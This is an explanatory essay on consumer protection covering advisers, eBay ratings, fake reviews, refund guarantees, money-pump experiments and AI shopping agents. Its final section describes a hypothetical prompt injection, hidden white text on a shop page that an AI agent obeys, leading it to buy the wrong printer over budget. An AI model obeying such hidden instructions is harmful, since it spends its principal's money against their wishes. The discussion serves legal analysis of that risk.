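Many advisers choose no better than their clients would, so delegating a decision to them doesn't necessarily improve it. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) compared the personal investments of Canadian advisers with those of their clients. The advisers mostly invested their own money in the same way, which suggests that conflicts of interest don't explain the clients' expensive portfolios. They traded often, bought what had recently risen, preferred expensive funds and diversified too little. Their net returns were about −3% a year, similar to their clients'.

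The advisers kept investing this way after they left the industry, so they weren't doing it to make sales. A duty of loyalty doesn't prevent bad advice that the adviser sincerely believes. The duty of care could help, but courts judge care partly by what other professionals do, and these habits were common.

*The Impact of Financial Advice on Trade Performance and Behavioral Biases* (Hoechle, Ruenzi and colleagues, 2017) uses a large Swiss bank's records to compare trades that the same customers made with and without advice. Advisers reduced some of the customers' biases but recommended poor stocks, and the losses from those stocks outweighed the benefit of less biased trading.

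Other advisers knowingly exploit clients' mistakes. Egan and colleagues found more misconduct at firms that serve ordinary households than at other advisory firms, and in counties with more retired people and fewer graduates. They suggest that some firms specialise in customers who don't know that advisers have public disciplinary records. A duty of loyalty is meant to prevent this, but the customers who need it most may be the least likely to notice a breach.

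Delegation also lets one person's mistakes harm more people. An adviser who chases past returns can damage the savings of every client, rather than those of a single household. Lost business and lawsuits then put pressure on the adviser to improve, but only if clients can tell bad advice from bad luck. The Canadian advisers kept investing the same way even though they were losing their own money too.

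## Reputation systems and marketplace guarantees

Clients who can't tell bad advice from bad luck might choose better if they knew how an adviser had treated earlier clients. A reputation system records past conduct so that buyers can avoid sellers who cheated others. Klein and Leffler (1981) noted in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that economists had long regarded reputations and brand names as private devices that make sellers keep their promises when no third party enforces them.

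The online marketplace eBay has one of the most studied reputation systems. After a purchase, the buyer has 60 days to rate the seller as positive, neutral or negative. eBay subtracts the negative ratings from the positive ones to get a score, and displays the percentage of positive ratings over the past year. If a seller ships a broken camera, the buyer can leave a negative rating, and the next buyer can read it and shop elsewhere.

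The first buyer still loses the full price, because the rating doesn't return their money. In the earlier two-group model, a reputation system lowers x, the share of wealth that people lose to exploitation each year. Refunds raise s, the share of the loss that they get back.

### When honesty pays

In *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*, Tadelis explains sellers' incentives with a simple game. A buyer values a product at $25 and pays $15 for it in advance. Shipping costs the seller $5, so an honest seller makes $10 and one who keeps the money and ships nothing makes $15. If the two will never trade again, a selfish seller cheats. The buyer gains $10 if the product ships and loses $15 if it doesn't, so a buyer who thinks the seller is honest by nature with probability p should pay only if 10p − 15(1 − p) ≥ 0, or p ≥ 60%.

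Now suppose the seller can make a second sale next month, and let δ be the value today of a dollar earned then. A seller who cheats at once makes $15 and loses the second sale. One who ships the first product makes $10, earns the buyer's trust and can cheat next month for $15. Shipping the first product is at least as profitable if 10 + 15δ ≥ 15, so δ must be at least a third. The second buyer can be a different person, as long as they know what happened to the first.

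For a seller who expects to keep trading indefinitely, the general condition is that the one-time gain from cheating must be smaller than the discounted future profit lost:

g < q × δπ/(1 − δ)

Here g is the gain from cheating once, π is the profit on each later honest sale, and q is the probability that the cheated buyer's warning ends the seller's business. In Tadelis's example, g is $5 and π is $10. If δ is 0.9 and every victim's warning works, cheating costs the seller $90 in future profit. Honesty is still more profitable than cheating as long as more than about one victim in 18 gives an effective warning.

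### What a good record is worth

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, measured how much buyers pay for a good record. One of the researchers, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a score above 2,000 with a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and prepared 200 pairs of similar lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his usual name and the other under a new one, with the same service for both.

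Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when Swanson used his usual name, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to nearly 19%. Some bidders also knew Swanson from earlier purchases, so part of the difference may reflect their own experience with him.

A second experiment tested how bad ratings affected sales. The researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two complaints that the goods did not match the description. Swanson then sold 35 more pairs of lots. The accounts with complaints sold 40% of their lots and those without sold 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few sales. Resnick and colleagues thought most buyers had looked only at the overall score, which hardly differed between the accounts, and had not clicked through to the complaints.

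Bad ratings seem to hurt established sellers more. Tadelis cites a study by Cabral and Hortaçsu in which a seller's weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8% after the first negative rating. He also describes research by Jin and Kato, who bought baseball cards on eBay and had professionals grade them. Sellers with good ratings were less likely to send counterfeits or nothing at all, but their genuine cards were no better in quality than other sellers'. Buyers still paid more for cards whose sellers claimed suspiciously high quality.

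### How sellers escape a bad record

A seller who can open a new account loses less than the full $90. If Swanson's premium applied to Tadelis's $15 product, a new name would bring in about $1.12 less per sale. If the lower price lasted for four sales, the seller would lose about $3.50 in present value, less than the $5 gained by cheating. It would have to last for at least seven sales to deter cheating. Resnick and colleagues pointed out that buyers therefore have to disadvantage all newcomers, including the honest ones.

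The table shows how each way of escaping a bad record changes the calculation in the $15 example, with δ at 0.9.

| Seller's situation | Gain from cheating once | Cost to the seller | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the same name, and every victim's warning works | $5 | $90 | No |
| Keeps the same name, and one victim in 30 gives an effective warning | $5 | $3 | Yes |
| Returns under a new name and accepts lower prices for four sales | $5 | $3.50 | Yes |
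| Buys $3 of fake reviews that cancel out the bad rating | $5 | $3 | Yes |
| Is making a last sale before leaving | $5 | $0 | Yes |

Cabral and Hortaçsu (2006) found that just before leaving eBay, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Some may have cheated because they were leaving. But bad ratings may also have caused some to leave, since sellers with worse reputations were more likely to do so.

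Ratings can expose a bad seller fairly quickly. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and calculated that ratings correctly identify a seller's type more than 95% of the time after 25 transactions. A seller who changes names every 20 sales would never reach 25 transactions under one name.

### Fake reviews and the rules against them

Sellers can also buy a good record. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2004), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, described eBay users who built up favourable ratings by buying things before they started selling. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, studied a more direct method, in which Amazon sellers recruit reviewers in large private groups on Facebook and other sites. The researchers collected data from these groups by hand and tracked the products' ratings, sales ranks, prices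 and advertising on Amazon.

Sellers bought reviews for many kinds of products, including some that already had high ratings and plenty of reviews. After the purchases, the average rating and the number of reviews rose significantly, but only briefly. A temporary change in Amazon's policy let the researchers isolate the effect of the manipulation, and they found that it increased sales substantially. Even a brief rise in ratings may be enough for a seller who plans to leave the marketplace soon.

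Making reviews more expensive to post reduces the number of fake ones. Tadelis cites a comparison of hotel ratings on two kinds of travel site. One kind lets anyone post a review. The other accepts reviews only from people who booked through the site, so a fake review costs the price of a room. Ratings were more extreme on the open sites, especially for hotels with many local competitors.

Legal penalties also raise the cost of faking reviews. In the United States, an FTC rule that took effect in October 2024 bans the sale and purchase of fake reviews and lets the agency seek civil penalties from businesses that knowingly break it. The rule largely exempts platforms that only host other people's reviews. Britain's ban, in force since April 2025, also requires firms that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fake ones, and the competition regulator can fine offenders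 up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The European Union has prohibited fake reviews since May 2022. Traders there may not claim that reviews come from real customers unless they have taken reasonable steps to check.

These bans deter sellers only if they are likely to be caught. Sellers who recruit reviewers in private groups and can reopen under a new name are hard to find. Platforms can see accounts and payments, so the British duty on platforms probably matters more than the threat of fining individual sellers.

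### The complaints that buyers don't make

Even genuine ratings omit many bad experiences. Of eBay's 44 million American transactions in October 2011, buyers rated 0.39% negatively and formally disputed 1%, according to Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014). A negative rating rarely ends a seller's business, so q in the honesty condition is lower than the share of victims who complain.

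Until May 2008, eBay sellers could give buyers negative ratings, and some buyers kept quiet for fear of retaliation. Tadelis cites evidence that many sellers retaliated within a day of receiving a negative rating. eBay then stopped sellers from giving negative ratings, and the quality of the marketplace improved. Researchers disagree about why. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, attribute 49% to 77% of the improvement to bad sellers losing business or leaving eBay. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found that sellers did not leave at a higher rate and concluded that the improvement came mainly from the remaining sellers behaving better. The two findings are partly compatible, because a bad seller can lose business without leaving.

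Many buyers still left no feedback after the change. Nosko and Tadelis (2015) studied this silence in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, using eBay's internal data. The median seller's ratings were 100% positive, and a seller with 98% was in the bottom tenth. Nosko and Tadelis proposed dividing a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, which counts silence as a bad sign. Suppose two sellers each make 100 sales. The first gets 60 positive ratings and no negative ones, and the second gets 79 positive and one negative. The second seller ranks lower on eBay's percentage (98.75% against 100%) but higher on the new measure (79% against 60%).

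In a randomised experiment, eBay showed some buyers search results that ranked sellers higher if they did well on the new measure. These buyers were more likely to return and buy again than buyers who saw the usual results. Tadelis favours keeping such measures secret, because sellers who knew about them would pester customers for ratings if they hadn't left any. He believes buyers can trust the platform to serve their interests when it ranks sellers, since it depends on repeat business. But a platform that ranks sellers by a secret measure has some of the influence that a financial adviser has over clients, usually without owing its customers a fiduciary duty.

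eBay has also given high-quality sellers a badge, which for a time was the only sign of reputation on its search page. It redesigned the badge because it thought the old criteria were unfair to sellers, as the researchers behind the study explained in the American Marketing Association's *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (2026). The old badge relied heavily on buyers' reviews, which can reflect things that sellers don't control. Hui, Jin and Liu (2025), in *Designing Quality Certificates*, describe the trade-off. Records of sellers' conduct, such as how often they cancel orders, give sellers a clearer reason to make an effort, but buyers' reports are more relevant to the experience of buying. A badge that ignored those reports entirely would carry no information about whether buyers regretted their purchases.

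### What changed when eBay added refunds

Many platforms have added guarantees or insurance to cover risks that ratings leave to buyers. *The Role of Platform Protection Insurance in the Sharing Economy* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2020) attributes the trend to biased, inflated and manipulated reviews. Under eBay's guarantee, a buyer whose item doesn't match its description can get a full refund, including original shipping, and the seller pays for the return.

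This changes the condition under which honesty is more profitable than cheating. In Tadelis's example, suppose a share r of cheated buyers claim a refund and eBay recovers the $15 from the seller each time. Cheating then earns $15(1 − r) on average, while honesty earns $10. If more than a third of victims claim, cheating earns less than honesty even on a seller's last sale. A seller who empties the account and disappears can still avoid paying, so the guarantee works best when the marketplace can hold sellers' money.

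*Reputation and Regulations*, by the economists Hui, Saeedi, Shen and Sundaresan, examines what happened after eBay introduced the guarantee. Buyers paid a smaller premium to sellers with a reputation badge. Sellers improved their quality, and low-quality sellers left at a higher rate. The researchers estimate that the guarantee raised total welfare, the combined benefit to everyone in the market, by 2.9%.

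According to Saeedi in Carnegie Mellon University's *What Is the Best Way To Protect Consumers Online?*, many eBay sellers with mediocre goods and reputations could no longer survive once they had to accept returns and pay for the shipping. Exaggerating an item's quality became expensive for those who stayed. The number of claims did not rise much, partly because buyers had less to complain about.

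The fall in the badge premium is direct evidence that one protection can replace another. Suppose a $100 item has a 1% chance of being worthless if the seller has a badge and a 5% chance otherwise. Without refunds, the badge is worth $4 to a buyer who cares only about the average loss. If the guarantee returns 90% of each loss, the badge is worth 40 cents. Buyers then have less reason to pay extra for a trustworthy seller, and the cost of bad sales moves from buyers to the sellers who made them. This resembles the case in the earlier model where the exploiters pay for the refunds and careful buyers don't have to subsidise anyone.

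How well a money-back guarantee replaces a seller's reputation depends on whether buyers believe they will get the refund. Roberts (2011), in *Can Warranties Substitute for Reputations?*, studied an online market with such a guarantee. The guarantee did not replace reputation in determining either the price or the chance of a sale, probably because buyers were slow to respond to it and doubted they would get their money back after a fraud. Che, Katayama and colleagues, in *Warranty, Seller Reputation, and Buyer Experience*, found that warranties partly replaced reputation in eBay's car auctions. A warranty raised the price of a car, but by less when the seller had a stronger reputation. This relationship was not statistically significant among professional dealers.

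A guarantee could also attract dishonest sellers by making buyers willing to trust strangers. The danger is greater if the platform pays refunds itself, because a dishonest seller then keeps the money even when the buyer claims a refund.

### Exploitation that leaves buyers satisfied

Ratings protect people with inconsistent preferences only from tricks that other buyers notice and report. In Gustafsson's example, a job candidate likes each new contract from a dean better than the last and gets exactly what the dean offered. If the university used eBay's rating system, the dean could collect three positive ratings each time three trades brought the candidate back to the original contract with $60 less. The next candidate with the same preferences would see an excellent record, and so would an AI agent that relied on ratings from agents that judge each trade separately.

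Even if the victim complains, a seller who exploits one customer and treats 199 others well would still have 99.5% positive ratings, slightly above the eBay average of 99.3% that Tadelis reports. Customers with coherent preferences may never see the exploitative offers, so their honest ratings can still mislead the people most at risk.

eBay's guarantee doesn't help the candidate either, because each contract matches its description. Nor does counting silence against sellers, if the candidate leaves a rating after each swap. Nosko and Tadelis treat buyers' return to eBay as a sign that they had a good experience, which is reasonable for most purchases. But a person with circular preferences also keeps coming back, and a platform that ranked sellers by repeat business would move the dean up the list.

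## Whether protected people become less careful or less consistent

Consumer protection reduces the harm people suffer from their mistakes, which could lead them to make more, an effect economists call moral hazard. Armstrong (2011), in *Economic Models of Consumer Protection Policies*, compares this to car insurance. Drivers take less care to lock their cars if their insurer covers the full cost of theft.

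Protection can make people less careful without making their preferences less coherent. Suppose checking an online seller takes a buyer £5 worth of effort and cuts the chance of losing £200 from 5% to 1%. The check saves £8 on average, so it is worth doing. If the buyer's bank refunds 90% of any loss, the check saves only 80p, and a buyer who maximises expected utility skips it. Most research on the side effects of protection is about this kind of carelessness. There is much less evidence on whether protection makes a person's preferences contradict one another more.

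### Contradictions in grocery shopping

Supermarket records give some idea of how incoherent people's preferences are when nobody is trying to pump money out of them. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum calculated how much an imaginary trader could extract from households whose purchases were inconsistent.

Suppose coffee costs $3 a pack and cereal $2, and a household buys six packs of coffee and four of cereal for $26. The next month the prices swap, and the household buys four packs of coffee and six of cereal, again for $26. In each month it could have had the other month's basket for $24. It therefore chose the first basket when the second was cheaper, and the second when the first was cheaper. A trader who could buy each basket at $24 and sell it to the household at $26 would make $4, or 7.7% of the $52 that the household spent.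 This percentage is the money pump index:

MPI = [p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₁)] / (p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two baskets, p₁ and p₂ are the prices in the two months, and p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p. Longer cycles add a term for each extra basket. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) defends the amount a trader could extract as a useful measure of how far a consumer is from maximising utility.

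Echenique and colleagues applied the index to the food purchases of 494 households in a Midwestern American city between 1991 and 1993. They divided the two years into 26 four-week periods. They found that 396 of the households contradicted themselves at least once, and the index averaged about 6%, or $12.80 on a typical month's food spending of $213. But on average, a household contradicted itself in only about three of the 325 possible pairs of periods. A trader who exploited all three would take roughly $77 over two years, about 1.4% of what the household spent on food.

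Even this figure may be too high. The records show shelf prices, but some customers used coupons and paid less. When Echenique and colleagues allowed for errors as large as the typical variation in coupon discounts, none of the contradictions was big enough to rule out perfectly consistent preferences. Their test tends to miss real contradictions, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, only about 5% of the contradictions were too big to attribute to error. Contradictions are also a poor guide to how thoughtfully people shop. When simulated households divided their budgets at random, only three or four of the 494 contradicted themselves.

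Finding the contradictions takes a lot of computation. With 26 periods there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so the researchers looked only at cycles of up to four baskets. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, a comment by Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues on the original paper, shows that the average index is impractical to calculate exactly in large datasets. An exploiter would need only one profitable cycle, but would also need the household's full shopping history.

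The index was higher for households that were poorer, older, smaller or less educated. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman found a similar pattern in an experiment with a large panel of Dutch households. People whose choices were one standard deviation more consistent had 15% to 19% more household wealth. The difference fits the idea that incoherence costs people money, but it is too large for grocery-sized losses to explain. Consistent people may also plan better, or make fewer mistakes of other kinds.

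### A money pump in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments produce contradictions much more reliably. In the best-known kind, people compare two bets with about the same average payoff, a safer one with a high chance of a small prize and a riskier one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, which economists call a preference reversal. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* (Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, 2013) reprints the results of a 1971 experiment by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. Participants chose the safer bet 529 times, and in 441 of those cases they priced the riskier bet higher. They chose the riskier bet 509 times and priced the safer bet higher in only 32 of those cases.

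In a transcript published by Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student chose between two bets. Bet A gave him an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost him 150. Bet B gave him a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points and otherwise lost him 100. He preferred B three times, yet valued A at 550 points and B at 400. Lichtenstein pointed out the inconsistency and walked him through a money pump. He bought A from her for 550 points, swapped it for B, and sold B back to her for 401. He was down 149 points and said he had noticed immediately.

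The student agreed that his answers didn't fit together and said he might change one of them. But he would still have been happier playing B, and he did not think 399 points was an honest price for A. He understood exactly how the money pump worked but didn't know which preference to give up.

One possible explanation for preference reversals is that people have stable preferences but make random mistakes when they choose or set prices. Berg and colleagues tested this. If q is the share of people who really prefer the safer bet, and mistakes in the two tasks are independent, then

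q(1 − q) = (ad − bc) / [(a + d) − (b + c)]

where a is the share of answers that favour the safer bet in both tasks and d is the share that favour the riskier bet in both. In share b, people choose the safer bet but price the riskier one higher, and in share c they do the reverse. The 1971 results put the right-hand side at 0.29. Since q(1 − q) can never exceed 0.25, random mistakes alone cannot explain them.

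Paying people according to how their bets turn out modestly reduces the rate of reversals, from 41% to 36% across earlier experiments. But with payments, the pattern of reversals usually does fit stable preferences plus random mistakes. In a new experiment, Berg and colleagues played out the bets and showed people the results without paying them. The reversal rate was still 39%, but the pattern again fitted random mistakes. Seeing the outcome of a choice seems to make some difference even when no money depends on it.

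### What people learn from being exploited

Other researchers have run money pumps on participants who gave contradictory answers. *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985) reports that this made reversals smaller in dollar terms but not much less frequent. *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990) reports a stronger effect. The researchers put participants whose choices and prices conflicted through a cycle of losing trades. Participants who then faced the same bets again quickly stopped giving exploitable answers. They also did better on new pairs of bets.

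Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2001), in *Rationality spillovers*, tested whether the lesson carries over to choices where nobody can lose money. Participants who had been through real money pumps also became more consistent about hypothetical bets on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. They mainly lowered their price for the riskier bet, which Lichtenstein's student had been unwilling to do.

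In 2007 Cherry and Shogren got similar results by explaining money pumps with made-up examples, without taking any money. This matters for consumer protection because it suggests that people can learn from a loss they don't bear. Afterwards, the participants also offered less for other bets with a low chance of winning. They may have learned only to distrust such bets, which would remove this contradiction but not others.

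Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, doubt that such experiments explain how people behave in real markets. In the laboratory, a person loses money within minutes of making a mistake and can see why. Outside the laboratory, they argue, open money pumps are rare except in confidence tricks, and people avoid those by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers. A person can follow such a rule for life without their preferences becoming consistent.

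### What people learn from trading

Ordinary trading corrects only the mistakes that cost the trader money. Suppose a mug is worth $10 to a bidder who offers $12 for it in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. If the next bid is $9, the bidder gets a bargain. If someone else bids $13, the bidder loses the auction. Neither result teaches the bidder that $12 was too much. The bidder overpays, and so has a reason to bid less next time, only if the second-highest bid is between $10 and $12.

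Loomes and colleagues tested how much people learn from repeated trading. One common anomaly, in which people ask a higher price for something they own than they would pay for it, faded with practice, but preference reversals did not. An earlier experiment by Cox and Grether found that reversals became somewhat less common over repeated auctions, but bidders also moved their prices toward the last auction's price.

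Copying the market price can look like learning. In an experiment by Knetsch, Tang and Thaler, groups of ten people traded coffee mugs in repeated auctions. When the second-best offer set the price, buyers offered more over time and sellers asked for less, so the gap between them shrank. When the ninth-best offer set the price, buyers offered less over time and sellers asked for more. If practice had revealed people's true valuations, the gap should have shrunk in both kinds of auction.

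The economist John List studied traders at a sports card market and found that the gap between buying and selling prices was smallest among the most experienced. Cafe Hayek (2009), an economics blog, quotes the summary of a larger study in which List and Millimet ran field experiments with more than 800 people and found that market experience makes preferences more consistent. But List also found that professional card dealers, whose livelihood depended on pricing cards, sometimes valued a set of good cards less when it came with a few extra, poorer ones.

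### The case that protection preserves mistakes

If people learn from losses, protecting them could stop them from learning. The legal scholars Klick and Mitchell, in *Government Regulation of Irrationality*, object that proposals to protect people from their own biases usually treat those biases as fixed. They argue that shielding people from the consequences of a bias may preserve it or make it worse, a danger they call cognitive hazard.

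Moral hazard should disappear soon after the protection does. Drivers who lose their theft insurance can start locking their cars the same day. Cognitive hazard would last longer, because people who never learned to recognise a mistake would still have to learn how.

If refunds discourage learning, how much that matters depends on how fast people would have learned without them. Suppose a mistake costs someone $100 in the first year, and people who bear the cost themselves reduce it by a fifth each year. Their total losses approach $500. If refunds stop the learning completely, the mistake keeps costing $100 a year, and the refunds reach $500 after five years. But if unprotected people would reduce the cost by only 1% a year, their total losses would approach $10,000, and the refunds would take 100 years to reach that amount.

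Klick and Mitchell want lawmakers to compare the harm a bias causes with the effect protection has on that bias, and to consider whether teaching people would work better. For some biases they would rather the law did nothing, because people differ so much in how biased they are.

Lawmakers may also have reasons not to teach. *Nudge Versus Boost* (Hertwig and Ryall, 2019) models a policymaker who can either use a bias to steer people, as automatic pension enrolment uses status quo bias, or cure it permanently at no cost. Even when the policymaker and the public agree that a cure would be best, the policymaker may withhold it because the bias would be useful if they disagreed about a later issue. The paper did not measure how often this happens, but it gives a reason for a bias to persist that is unrelated to how well people learn.

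### How a price cap can raise prices

The most precise argument that protection can backfire is that it can make people less careful. In *Consumer Protection and the Incentive to Become Informed*, Armstrong, Vickers and Zhou (2009) analysed a market in which finding out about prices takes effort, and showed that a legal limit on prices can raise what buyers pay.

A simple version has two sellers of an identical product, which costs them nothing to supply and which buyers value at $100. Every buyer sees one seller's price for free and can see the other's with $7 worth of effort. Each seller has a reason to charge a high price, because some buyers see only that price, and a reason to undercut its rival, because other buyers compare. A rival could easily undercut a predictable price, so both sellers vary their prices. In a stable outcome, about 90% of buyers compare prices, and comparing saves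 them $7 on average, the same as the value of the effort.

Now suppose the law caps the price at $75. If buyers behaved as before, all prices would fall by a quarter and everyone would gain. But the difference between high and low prices would also shrink by a quarter, so comparing prices would save only $5.25 and some buyers would stop. Sellers would then face less competition and raise their prices within the cap. This would continue until comparing saved $7 again, with only about 80% of buyers still doing it.

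| | No cap | $75 cap, before buyers react | $75 cap, after buyers react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of buyers who compare prices | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Average price paid by those who don't compare | $16.13 | $12.10 | $20.60 |
| Average price paid by those who do | $9.13 | $6.85 | $13.60 |
| Saving from comparing | $7.00 | $5.25 | $7.00 |

Both kinds of buyer pay about $4.50 more than they did without the cap. This result holds only if comparing prices takes every buyer the same effort and the cap is not low enough to remove all price differences. With a cap of $15, for example, nobody would compare and everyone would pay $15, which is less than the $16.13 that buyers spent on average without a cap, counting their effort.

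Armstrong and colleagues found a similar effect when consumers can refuse to receive marketing. Sellers then compete less on price, and everyone can end up worse off. The buyers in both models remain coherent and take less care because care has become less valuable to them.

### British bank customers after the refund rule

Frontier Economics studied the first year of Britain's refund rule for victims of bank transfer scams and found that customers had not become less careful. It used several kinds of evidence, but some of it could not have revealed a change.

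The share of claims from people who had claimed before rose, but the increase began before the rule took effect in October 2024 and didn't speed up afterwards. Some increase is inevitable, since the number of people who have ever been scammed grows over time. The figures also leave out people who claimed from two different firms.

Firms rejected few claims for lack of caution, but nobody recorded these rejections before the rule, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Some firms also said the standard was hard to apply, so the low rejection rates may partly reflect firms no longer trying to argue that customers had been careless.

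Most of the people interviewed saw no clear change in how careful people were, and consumer groups rejected outright the idea that protection makes people less careful. Some payment firms disagreed, especially about small purchases. One said that buyers no longer had any reason to check a stranger selling expensive trainers on Facebook Marketplace. The number of scam payments gives the firms' view some support. It fell from about 39,600 a month before the rule to 34,700 after it, but rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly in low-value scams such as fake sales. Part of that rise may have come from fraudsters asking victims for several small payments instead of a large one.

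Getting a refund seems to change what people expect. In a January 2025 survey, 53% of people who had received a refund were confident they would get their money back if it happened again. The figure was 30% among victims who had not received one and 25% among people who had never been victims. This confidence could make people less careful later, but the survey didn't measure how carefully they checked their payments.

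Only 51% of people scammed since the rule began had tried to get a refund, and 45% of the rest thought it was impossible or hadn't realised they could. A rule can't make people careless if they don't know it protects them, so the first year was a weak test of its effect, and the result could change as more people hear about the rule.

Some customers may be abusing the rule by inventing scams. The value of claims that firms suspected of being false rose from about £2.4 million a quarter to £2.8 million, but all of the increase came from medium and large firms outside the earlier voluntary code. Customers who invent scams are dishonest but not necessarily careless, and they may be paying close attention to the rules. None of the British evidence tests coherence. Testing it would require something like offering the bets from the preference-reversal experiments to victims who got refunds and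 victims who didn't.

### Mistakes that are hard to learn from

Even people who bear the full cost of a mistake often get little chance to learn from it. The participants in Chu and Chu's experiment could correct themselves a few minutes later, but someone who moves a pension into a bad annuity may find out years later and never face the same decision again. Refunding that person would prevent very little learning. The argument that protection prevents learning is much stronger for small, frequent purchases, where people discover their mistakes quickly and can afford the losses.

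The form of protection probably matters too. A British customer who gets a refund has usually discovered the scam, reported it and answered the bank's questions, so they know what went wrong. If a bank blocks the payment without explanation, or the law bans the contract, the customer may never learn they were about to make a mistake. Cherry and Shogren's made-up examples suggest that an explanation could teach the customer some of what they would otherwise miss.

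Other institutions reduce a bias directly, rather than compensating people for it or letting them suffer the consequences. The legal scholars Jennifer Arlen and Stephan Tontrup studied the endowment effect, the reluctance to give up what one owns that kept most people in Knetsch's earlier experiment from swapping their mug or candy bar. In *Does the Endowment Effect Justify Legal Intervention?* (2015), they found that people who were reluctant to trade on their own became more willing when they acted through an agent or decided by a group vote. Sharing responsibility gave them less to regret if the decision went badly. But because the improvement came from how they made the decision, they may become just as reluctant again when they decide alone.

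## Which protections cover purchases made by AI agents

Shoppers can now delegate purchases to software. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets some American subscribers pay through the chatbot if they approve each payment with a biometric check such as Face ID. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper by the law professor Christoph Busch, cites an estimate that AI agents could handle 10% to 20% of online purchases by 2030. As of November 2026, no American, British or EU law in force had been written for purchases by AI agents, according to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026*, a guide from Chargeflow, which sells payment-dispute software. Courts and banks therefore have to apply rules designed for human shoppers.

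The rules that cover an AI agent's purchases protect the principal, the person or firm the agent acts for. The principal owns the money, is bound by the contract and receives any refund. The agent has no money of its own to lose and no right to sue.

Suppose a customer tells an AI agent to buy a laser printer for at most 200 pounds, euros or dollars. The agent misreads an accurate product page and pays 260 for an inkjet printer that another shop sells for 180. The customer has the wrong kind of printer and has paid 60 more than the limit and 80 more than the other shop charges.

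### Cancelling the purchase

In Britain and the EU, the customer's simplest option is the 14-day right to cancel, because it applies no matter who made the mistake. The customer returns the printer and gets back the 260, usually minus the return postage. In *AI shopping agents*, the law firm CMS expects returns to solve the problem in most cases, but the right doesn't cover hotel bookings for fixed dates.

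Cancelling may be harder for the agent itself. The EU's new online withdrawal function is designed for someone looking at a screen, but many agents buy through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs exchange instructions directly. Busch suggests that sellers might have to offer a "withdrawal API" as well as a button.

He also points out that EU law requires consumers to acknowledge explicitly that an order obliges them to pay, and that it is unclear whether an agent can do this for them. The Consumer Rights Directive does not bind consumers to orders that lack this acknowledgement, so if an agent's click doesn't count, the customer may never have owed the 260.

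Delegation also makes cancellation more useful against circular preferences. Gustafsson's job candidate had no reason to cancel the last swap, because that would have meant returning to a contract they liked less. But suppose an AI agent with circular preferences pays £20 for each of three switches between phone contracts and ends up with the original one. The customer, who doesn't share those preferences, sees a £60 bill for nothing and has good reason to cancel all three switches, but they have to notice the bill in time.

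American customers have no general right to cancel an online purchase, so they depend on the shop's returns policy or on the law of mistakes. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 states have adopted, covers contracts made by "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that an AI agent can probably bind its user to a contract. But an individual may get out of the contract if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error, and providers can't remove this right through their terms.

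The right may not cover the printer. The act refers to errors that an individual makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 10 instead of 1 on a shop's website. Here the customer's own agent made the error, so the right would apply only if a court treated that error as the customer's. The customer would also have to report the error promptly and must not have benefited from the purchase.

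Many providers make their agents ask for confirmation before paying, which prevents some mistakes but also makes customers responsible for the ones they miss. If the agent has made an error and the customer taps "yes" without reading a screen that shows "inkjet printer, $260", the customer probably loses the right to get out of the contract because they had a chance to correct the error.

### Who was deceived?

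Nobody lied about the printer in this example. Suppose instead that the shop's page tells AI agents, in white text on a white background, that the printer is a laser model and fits any budget. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that an AI system reads. A human visitor wouldn't see it, but the agent obeys it.

British and EU law on misleading practices usually depends on how a practice would affect the average consumer, and Busch notes that EU consumer law assumes this consumer is human. A shop could argue that invisible text misleads no one. A regulator could reply that the text deceived the customer through their agent, leading them to pay for a printer they didn't want. The regulator's argument fits the purpose of the law better, but Malloch and Rust (2026), in *Custobots and consumer law*, question whether the existing tests will still be appropriate when software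 does the buying.

A false countdown timer may break the law because it would hurry an average person, even if the AI agent making the purchase ignored it. Busch expects agents to resist at least some tricks that work on people, but calls this benefit plausible but unproven. Studies disagree on whether language models share human biases. Changes to an image that no person would notice can also alter what an AI system detects in it.

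Courts could use an average AI agent as their standard instead of the average consumer, but that agent would be hard to define because the same model can be cautious or reckless depending on its instructions. Customers with below-average agents would also bear more of their own losses, as careless human buyers do now.

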